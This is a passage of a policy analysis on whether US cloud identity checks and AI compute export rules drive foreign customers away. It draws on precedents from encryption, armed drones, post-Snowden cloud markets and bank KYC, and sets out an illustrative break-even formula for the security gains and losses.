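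But a count of products is weak evidence of how many customers switched, since a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Hoffman and colleagues found that many of the new products were for email and private networks, which were growing quickly with the internet. They did not try to separate this growth from the effect of US rules. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of their research.

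A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. Both agencies had an interest in defending the controls, but they conceded that the controls sometimes cost sales. Customers could not test how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label, even if it was less secure than claimed.

The government soon relented and eased the rules in stages from 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Regulations issued in January 2000 let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. The controls therefore ended before anyone could see whether companies like Brokat would take a large part of the software market.

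Encryption was unusually easy for foreigners to replace because a German programmer could write it once and sell a million copies at almost no extra cost. AI chips are harder to replace because Huawei has to manufacture every one it sells.

### Armed drones

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule also pointed to drones. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* suggests that American limits on drone exports arguably let Chinese drones flood the world. This is the strongest precedent for the argument that US cloud rules drive foreign customers to other providers.

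The United States follows the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among governments to restrain exports of missiles and large drones. For years the US rarely sold armed drones, even to countries it supplied with other weapons. China is not a member and was willing to sell them.

Some buyers went directly from American to Chinese suppliers. The United Arab Emirates bought China's Wing Loong II after the United States refused to sell it an armed version of the Predator, according to The Economist's *Predator pricing*. Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia also bought Chinese armed drones, although all of them are American security partners.

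In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied which countries obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to obtain them, other things being equal. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do so, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market. In Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, they count 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, compared with three before 2011.

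China later lost its lead in armed-drone sales to Turkey. Of 69 sales by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023, Turkey made 65 percent, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). The figures leave out other sellers and count small and large orders equally, so they do not measure how much money American companies lost.

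Turkey's success has other explanations. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) says Turkey's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. Turkey also delivers quickly, and buyers had seen the TB2 succeed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Some would probably have chosen it even if an American drone had been available.

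Loosening the American policy did not bring the customers back. Washington reinterpreted its commitments in July 2020 to make sales easier, but by then buyers had two established alternatives, and CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. American sales also still came with conditions. Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense* lists monitoring of how the buyer uses the drones, a ban on reselling them and limits on their weapons.

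### American clouds after Snowden

The Snowden disclosures were a test of how distrust of the US government affects American cloud companies. They revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from large internet companies. In August 2013, two months after the first reports, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro 2013) forecast that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion by 2016. Castro worked for ITIF, the think tank that opposed the 2024 identity checks.

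The forecast relied on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Ten percent of its foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. From this, Castro assumed that American companies would eventually lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market, though he acknowledged that the data were thin. But a company that cancels one project may keep many others with the same provider.

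Castro's tables also show why growing revenue would not have disproved the forecast:

| Scenario | US share of foreign market, 2014 | US share, 2016 | US revenue abroad, 2014 | US revenue abroad, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosures | 85% | 75% | $64.5 billion | $85.4 billion |
| Low loss | 80% | 65% | $60.7 billion | $74.0 billion |
| High loss | 80% | 55% | $60.7 billion | $62.6 billion |

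Even in the worst case, American companies would have earned slightly more abroad in 2016 than in 2014, because the market was growing so fast. Castro expected their market share to drop by ten percentage points even without any disclosures, so a falling share would not have proved him right.

Other forecasts were higher. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* estimated that losses could reach $180 billion, counting a broader range of IT services. In June 2015, ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* said the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because the whole technology industry had suffered and foreign customers were "shunning" American companies.

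American cloud providers gained revenue and market share in Europe, where distrust should have hurt them badly. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in the trade magazine CIO, American companies' revenue from cloud infrastructure in Western Europe had grown two and a half times since the disclosures, to more than $2 billion. The combined share of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM had risen by a third, to 40 percent in 2015.

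The rise in market share is the better evidence against Castro's forecast. The US International Trade Commission also found in 2017 that the four companies' share of the European market had grown steadily since 2012.

These figures do not rule out that some customers left. Forrester's later analysis, *PRISM's Business Impact*, found that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners. It lowered the estimated loss to $47 billion over three years, across cloud services and outsourcing. That is still a large loss, and American clouds might have grown even faster without Snowden's revelations. Smaller American providers may also have lost customers while the four giants gained them.

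These dollar amounts are all difficult to compare with what happened. Castro used a figure of $113.9 billion for the foreign cloud market in 2016, but USITC cites an estimate of about $38.5 billion. Most of the difference is probably due to definitions, because Castro relied on data from Gartner, which at the time counted some online advertising as a cloud service.

Distrust did little damage partly because American clouds offered lower prices and introduced new services faster, according to IAPP's *US cloud services seeing major growth in Europe*. They also built more than a dozen data centers in Europe, which helped persuade customers that their data would be safe. USITC put the four companies' spending on European data centers at about $2 billion in 2016 alone. Many customers encrypted more of their data instead of moving it.

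European businesses kept buying from American clouds after learning about the NSA's mass surveillance, so most would probably have tolerated being asked about their owners under the 2024 identity checks. But the surveillance hadn't delayed anyone opening an account, so the disclosures are weak evidence of whether delays or paperwork would have driven customers away.

### Identity checks at banks and AI developers

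Under a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, American banks have had to collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from each new individual customer since October 2003, and then verify who the person is. The 2024 cloud proposal also called its procedure a customer identification program and used the same "reasonable belief" test.

The banks' experience is a poor test of whether such rules drive customers elsewhere, however, because the banks' customers had few places to go. The rule covered foreign banks' branches in the United States, and other financial centers had similar requirements under international standards. A Portuguese company that disliked Citibank's questions would have faced much the same ones at a bank in Lisbon. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, the company could have chosen a French cloud without filling out a new form. For the same reason,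 the banks' review costs, which featured in the 2024 dispute, are not evidence of how many customers would leave a cloud.

AI developers have started to restrict their own customers. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organizations for a government-issued identity document before they could use its most advanced models through its programming interface. A business that objects can often switch to another developer's model by changing a small part of its software, which is far easier than moving its databases to another cloud.

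OpenAI tightened its block on users in China in July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered those users free credits and help with moving to Chinese models. This shows how fast competitors react when a company turns customers away, but not how many customers accepted the offers. Some Chinese businesses could also keep using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and those that did stayed with an American company.

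In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. A ban like this is closer to the November 2026 rule than to the 2024 identity checks, because the customer cannot keep its access by proving who it is. OpenAI's document check would be a better guide to how ordinary customers behave, but OpenAI has not published how many organizations gave up at that step.

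### What Huawei's 5G success shows

Oracle's Glueck and other opponents of cloud and chip rules cite Huawei's success in 5G networks as a warning. But Glueck attributes that success to "aggressive pricing and state-backed financing", which let Huawei build networks in many countries. Operators then found it too expensive to replace Huawei's equipment.

None of this involves a customer leaving an American supplier because of a US rule. By the time operators were buying 5G networks, the United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment. Huawei's main Western rivals were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Even under looser US export rules, an operator in Kenya would have had no American network to buy.

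The case supports Glueck's point that early sales matter, but American companies made most of the early sales in cloud computing. The reluctance to switch that keeps an operator with Huawei also keeps a European bank with Amazon. That reluctance would help Huawei mainly where governments and companies are still choosing their first large AI systems.

Chinese state banks could finance data centers as they financed telephone networks, and a poor country might prefer cheap credit to a faster chip. But Huawei won in 5G with plenty of equipment and low prices, whereas it is short of AI chips and has been raising their price.

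### When customers really left

Losses should be more likely when customers can find a close substitute, when switching is cheap, and when the United States acts alone. The cases mostly fit this, but not perfectly:

| Case | Close substitute | Cheap to switch | US acting alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes, from Europe | Yes, with each new order | Largely | Chinese buyers left; overall US share fell and recovered |
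| Encryption | Yes, from many countries | Often | Partly, since other producers also had controls | Some clear losses, total unknown |
| Armed drones | Yes, from China and then Turkey | Yes, with each new order | No, but China was outside the arrangement | Many buyers went elsewhere |
| 2013 disclosures | For basic services | Not for existing customers | Mostly, in customers' eyes | US share in Europe rose |
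| Bank identity checks | Yes, but with similar checks | Sometimes | No | Little reason to leave |

Satellites had all three features, yet the American industry recovered while the rules were still in force. The buyers who clearly went elsewhere were mostly those who had no choice because the US government refused to supply them, such as Chinese satellite operators and the United Arab Emirates. Paperwork and distrust cost American companies some sales, but many customers put up with both when the American product was better or cheaper.

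The 2024 identity checks would have created paperwork and distrust but would not have turned ordinary customers away. For new customers who want only a small server, the checks look most like the encryption rules, so some small American hosts might have lost business to a foreign competitor that advertised easier sign-up. A customer with years of data at Amazon is much more like the European companies that stayed after 2013.

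Compute limits require providers to refuse customers, so drones are the closest precedent. But China could build an armed drone for nearly any government that wanted one, while it cannot yet supply large AI clusters abroad. The November 2026 rule also covers American chips in European data centers, which closes the route that Chinese satellite operators took when they turned to Europe.

The drone market took years to change. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021, a year after the United States loosened its policy. If Huawei solves its memory shortage around 2030, governments that the United States has denied chips may by then be ready to buy from Huawei, and a later change in American policy might not win them back.

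## What does security lose or gain when a customer leaves?

When the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese drones, the United States lost a sale and any say over how the buyer used them. When a customer leaves an American cloud, the United States may also lose information, because the provider runs the customer's machines every day. The security premise is true only if the total losses from departing customers outweigh what a rule gains by stopping or exposing the customers it targets. Neither supporters nor opponents of the rules appear to have published that calculation.

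### What investigators would no longer see

An American provider knows who pays for an account, how many chips it uses and how much data goes in and out. It normally doesn't look at the customer's files, but US authorities can order it to hand them over. In 2022 they used foreign-intelligence law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. So agencies use this power a lot, but the figure doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to businesses renting servers, or what the agencies learned.

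Such an order would not work on a customer who had moved to Huawei. If the customer had moved to a French provider, US investigators would usually have to ask France for help. For most customers, this loss of access makes no difference to security, because US intelligence agencies have no use for ordinary business records such as dental appointments.

Hackers are a more serious case. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition fears that identity checks would push them to foreign hosts that ignore investigators. But moving could also make hackers easier to stop, because a company under attack can block an obscure foreign host more easily than it can block Amazon, whose addresses the company's suppliers also use. US intelligence agencies face tighter legal limits on monitoring networks inside the United States than abroad, so the National Security Agency might be able to track a hacker the FBI has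 lost. There seem to be no public figures on how many attackers have changed hosts because of an identity check, so it is hard to say whether security loses or gains more.

When Chinese AI developers leave American clouds, Washington probably loses less visibility than opponents of the November 2026 rule suggest. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, describes two large rentals. The Chinese company INF Tech used 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 more through the Japanese provider Datasection. American cloud companies ran neither service, so Washington would have had to learn about them from foreign operators or from its own spying.

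### Revenue, influence and the off switch

Lost revenue harms security only indirectly, and one departing customer matters little to a company that has already sold most of next year's capacity.

The influence that comes with foreign customers is easier to connect to security. *Governing Through the Cloud* recounts how Microsoft helped defend the Ukrainian government's systems and networks after Russia invaded in 2022. A Chinese provider would probably not have done the same. This is one case, and Microsoft might have helped even if Ukraine had used only its desktop software. But it suggests that the most valuable foreign customers may be friendly governments, which are also the most likely to resent new American reporting rules.

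Egan and Heim argue that developers who can easily rent American machines come to rely on American software, such as Nvidia's, and have less reason to build their own. Nvidia's long hold on the Chinese market fits this argument. But DeepSeek's tools for moving code between Nvidia and Huawei chips could weaken that dependence.

The US government also loses the power to cut off a customer who leaves. Egan and Heim considered this power a major advantage of renting chips over exporting them, because a provider can shut off access to a rented chip at any time but nobody can recall one exported to China. They used this point to argue against a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds. In their view, US companies would lose market share under a ban while China built its own machines or found access elsewhere.

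The power is valuable only for customers the US government might someday want to stop, so it loses no value when the dental-software company leaves. Using the power also gives other customers a reason to leave. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two models was brief, but European cloud providers were still using the risk of sudden shutoffs as a selling point in November.

### What a rule could gain

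A rule that denies computing power to a Chinese developer can slow it considerably. A Blackwell chip trains models roughly twice as fast as an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months. If Tencent had only 5,000 H100s at home, the same run would take about a year and a half.

It is harder to say how much safer that delay would make the United States. Tencent might use the model for games and advertising, or the Chinese military might use it for planning. A developer may also find more efficient methods or buy smuggled chips. The US government has itself reduced the benefit by allowing sales of H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage in the short term. It also points out that policymakers have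 not settled what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success.

Identity records could help investigators even if the checks stop no customers. Knowing an owner's verified identity might link ten accounts that otherwise look unrelated, or give the police someone to question. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained in 2024 that, more than three years after President Trump's order, there was still no reliable data on which cloud products attackers used or how much harm they did with them. The Commerce Department, which wanted the rule, had not provided that data.

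The last possible gain is a warning when someone trains a very large model. A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time the customer has them and the share of that speed the customer probably achieves. Network traffic and electricity use can improve the estimate. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks are probably training a model. The provider still cannot see what the model is for, and a customer might change the pattern to avoid detection.

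A US provider can also give warning about a customer only while the customer stays. A reporting rule that drives developers away loses the information it was meant to collect from them. A compute limit gives up that information by design, since a provider that refuses a customer learns nothing about what the customer trains elsewhere.

### A break-even calculation

These gains and losses have no common unit, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how they trade off.

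Suppose a rule targets m customers. A share r of them find an equally good substitute, which could be a foreign cloud or a false name on an American one, and the rule stops the rest. Each customer stopped means an amount of harm, h, avoided. The rule also applies to L lawful customers, and each one who leaves costs US security an amount c. If a share d of the lawful customers leave, the gain is m(1 − r)h and the loss is dLc. The two are equal when:

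d = m(1 − r)h / (Lc)

In a hypothetical case with 20 targeted customers and 10,000 lawful ones, stopping a targeted customer is worth 100 times as much as keeping a lawful one. If half of the targeted customers find a substitute, the rule stops the other ten, and the departure of 1,000 lawful customers (10 percent) would cancel out the gain. If 90 percent find a substitute, the rule stops only two, and 200 lawful departures (2 percent) would cancel it out.

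Existing customers rarely switch, so even a 2 percent loss among them would be large, but a provider could much more easily lose 2 percent of new customers.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Lost visibility.** A targeted customer who moves to an equal substitute costs nothing in the formula, but investigators may lose sight of it. If that costs 10c each time, the rule with r at 90 percent loses 180c of its 200c gain, and it breaks even at 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent.
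- **Destinations.** The cost c is an average. If 95 of every 100 departing customers go to allied clouds at no cost to security and five go to Huawei, c is only a twentieth of the harm from a move to Huawei.
- **Records.** Identity files may help to solve crimes even when the rule stops nobody, which would raise the break-even share.
- **Customers who stay.** American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank, warns that broad limits on remote access could force American universities to get licenses for foreign students who use cloud services. It gives no estimate of the research that would be lost.
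- **Time.** If Huawei can supply far more chips in 2030, r will rise, and a rule that was worth having in 2026 may no longer be.

The formula also helps to compare identity checks on every foreign customer with rules for very large users. The numbers below are invented too, in units where the departure of an ordinary business costs 1:

| Rule | m | r | h | L | c | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
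| Checks on all foreign customers, aimed at hackers | 1,000 | 95% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| The same, if departures hardly matter | 1,000 | 95% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Checks and refusals for very large AI users | 20 | 50% | 100 | 200 | 5 | 100% |
| The same, if each lawful user matters more | 20 | 50% | 100 | 200 | 50 | 10% |

Broad checks look bad in the top row because they inconvenience a million customers to stop 50 hackers. But the customers most likely to leave over a form are people with small servers, and many would go to European hosts. Their departure may do almost no harm to security, in which case the rule could still be justified even if one customer in twenty left.

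A rule that covers only very large users has the advantage of affecting few lawful customers. In the third row, the rule would still break even if all of them left. That advantage shrinks if the customers are important. A French AI laboratory that moved its training to Chinese machines might do more damage than the departure of thousands of web shops. The laboratory would currently struggle to find enough of those machines, which is another reason to expect fewer departures under the narrow rule.

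### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed a rule of this kind in October 2023, three months before the Commerce Department proposed checks on everyone. Their checks would begin once a customer's total use reached roughly the number of operations needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They estimated that this training cost about $50 million. Only a handful of models then met that threshold.

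The provider already counts chip hours for billing and can convert them into operations, so it would not need to look at the customer's data. It would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, since a customer who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with sales staff in advance. They also expected most customers to be either far below or well above the threshold.

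Customers above the threshold would face more intrusive checks than the dental-software company would have faced in 2024. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, the home addresses and identity numbers of owners and key staff, and a general statement of what the computing was for. It would also report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern. A company spending $50 million on one training run can afford to answer these questions, though it may still dislike them.

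Identity checks alone do not stop a customer from training AI models. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to need a license before selling this much computing power to anyone on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. They did not want to extend the requirement to other Chinese companies until the checks had shown how large the risk was. The November 2026 rule goes much further by covering Chinese companies above 12 million TPP whether or not they are on the list.

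Customers could try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting their work among providers, as bank customers split up transactions when US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. An AI developer might train for three weeks with each of four providers and never reach the threshold for total computation with any of them. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim co-wrote, proposes that providers also measure how fast a customer's cluster can compute. Each of the four providers would then notice a cluster large enough for a reportable run, even though the customer left after three weeks.

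Providers could also share information about their customers, but doing so may break antitrust law because they are competitors. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this. They also suggested a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

*Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the checks to American developers as well, because they could just as easily produce a dangerous model. This might drive away fewer foreign customers, since a foreign laboratory that has to answer the same questions as its American rivals has less reason to think that Washington is singling it out. But it could still avoid the questions by using a provider outside the US, and so could American developers once the checks applied to them.

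The paper also describes a method that might ease developers' fears about trade secrets. Some AI chips have a protected area in which a customer's code can run without the provider seeing it. The chip could then certify a fact, such as whether the customer had used a certain dataset, and reveal nothing else. Researchers had not fully tested such methods in commercial data centers when the paper came out in March 2024.

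A rule for very large users would do almost nothing about ordinary hackers, who need only a few cheap servers. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the government already had a separate plan to check all customers, and suggested combining the two, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest users. The combined plan would again cover the many lawful customers who make broad checks risky. Whether the light checks are worthwhile depends on the evidence about hacking, which is thin, and the case for monitoring large AI clusters does not strengthen that evidence.

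Since 2025 the debate has moved from customer forms to the government's legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing the Remote Access Security Act would require more know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Officials, who previously had to approve or block individual shipments, would have to track how much computing power customers build up and use over time. The institute asks whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than export officials to supply that information.

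*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's version of the Act defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Oracle's Ken Glueck thinks the bill reaches much too far. Both concerns could be reasonable, because Congress can give BIS a broad power and BIS can then use it on only a few very large customers.

### What allies would add

If France and Japan adopted the same identity checks as the United States, fewer lawful customers would have a reason to leave, and fewer hackers or restricted developers would find a substitute. In the first example, an agreement that reduced r from 90 to 50 percent would raise the break-even share from 2 to 10 percent. Acting alone has the opposite effect. The presidential advisory committee had also warned that the 2021 plan could cause friction with allies.

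Both proposals take banking as their model. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards for banks' customer checks and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. Its members then check customers from those countries more closely. Cloud computing does not appear to have an equivalent.

*Governing Through the Cloud* offers a more modest arrangement that might suit Europe. If a French company trained a large model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would report the run to the French government, which would share some of the information with Washington. ITIF had warned that reports on foreign AI training would become a second CLOUD Act. Under this plan, European companies would at least answer to their own governments. But the French government would learn more about the company, which some developers might also dislike.

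Governments may not want to adopt common rules. Some may attract AI companies by promising to ask fewer questions, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. India, Japan and Britain are building their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that foreign governments are already wary of the Remote Access Security Act because it would give Washington sweeping authority over a service that crosses borders.

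The United States could pressure other countries to adopt the checks by supplying advanced chips only to those that do. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this a "club approach" and warns that it could seriously hurt American chip makers. It would also work only while the United States and its partners make the best chips. The reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that excluded countries might not try to join the club, since governments that Washington placed in the second tier did not see the rule as an invitation to do so.

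This pressure works much better for rules on AI clusters than for checks on ordinary customers. The November 2026 rule already applies to a Japanese data center because it uses Nvidia chips, whether or not Japan has passed a similar law. A small French host that rents out general-purpose servers doesn't need controlled AI chips, so the US has little leverage over it. Broad identity checks therefore depend much more on allies' willingness to adopt them, and allies have less reason to do so because there is little evidence that the checks stop hackers.

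China is unlikely to join any such scheme. For Chinese developers, r will depend mainly on the number of chips that Huawei can make and that smugglers can deliver.

### Voluntary reports

American cloud providers that suspect a customer of misuse cannot always tell the government. Current law generally forbids them to disclose customers' content or records to it, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. On 26 June 2026, Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, announced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The bill faces the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

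Suppose an American provider notices that a new company in Singapore has rented 3,000 chips and sends most of its results to Shenzhen. Today, the provider's lawyers might advise it to keep quiet or close the account. Under the bill, the provider could report this to the Commerce Department, which might already know the company's owners from another case.

Honest customers would have no new forms to fill out and no wait to use their accounts, so this approach should drive away far fewer of them than the 2024 proposal. It might still worry Europeans who already distrust the CLOUD Act, because an American provider could pass on records based on a suspicion, with no court involved. Much would depend on which records the bill covers and how it defines a customer "associated with" an adversary.

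The security gain might also be small, because a provider that reports a large customer risks losing it to a competitor that doesn't report its customers. A provider loses little revenue by reporting small accounts, so the Commerce Department could receive many tips about hackers' cheap servers and few about the big AI clusters that the sponsors want to stop. A provider that fears bad publicity or export penalties might report a large customer anyway.

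The sponsors describe the bill differently. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026) that it will require cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but both announcements present it as a way to let companies report what they notice.

Moolenaar's description better fits an earlier draft by Gottheimer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated 11 January, would have made US providers verify all their foreign customers. They would also have had to notify intelligence agencies of any customers linked to "specified foreign entities", a category in US tax law that includes listed Chinese military companies. Although its title refers to training AI models, the draft had no minimum size, so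 the dental-software company would have faced the checks too.

The January draft would also have required the Commerce Department to tell Congress, for five years, what percentage of cloud customers were specified foreign entities and what percentage of those used the services maliciously. Both sides of this debate could have used those figures, which would have given the first official estimate of how many customers a rule needs to stop and how many it would only inconvenience. The sponsors' announcements of the June bill do not mention such a report.
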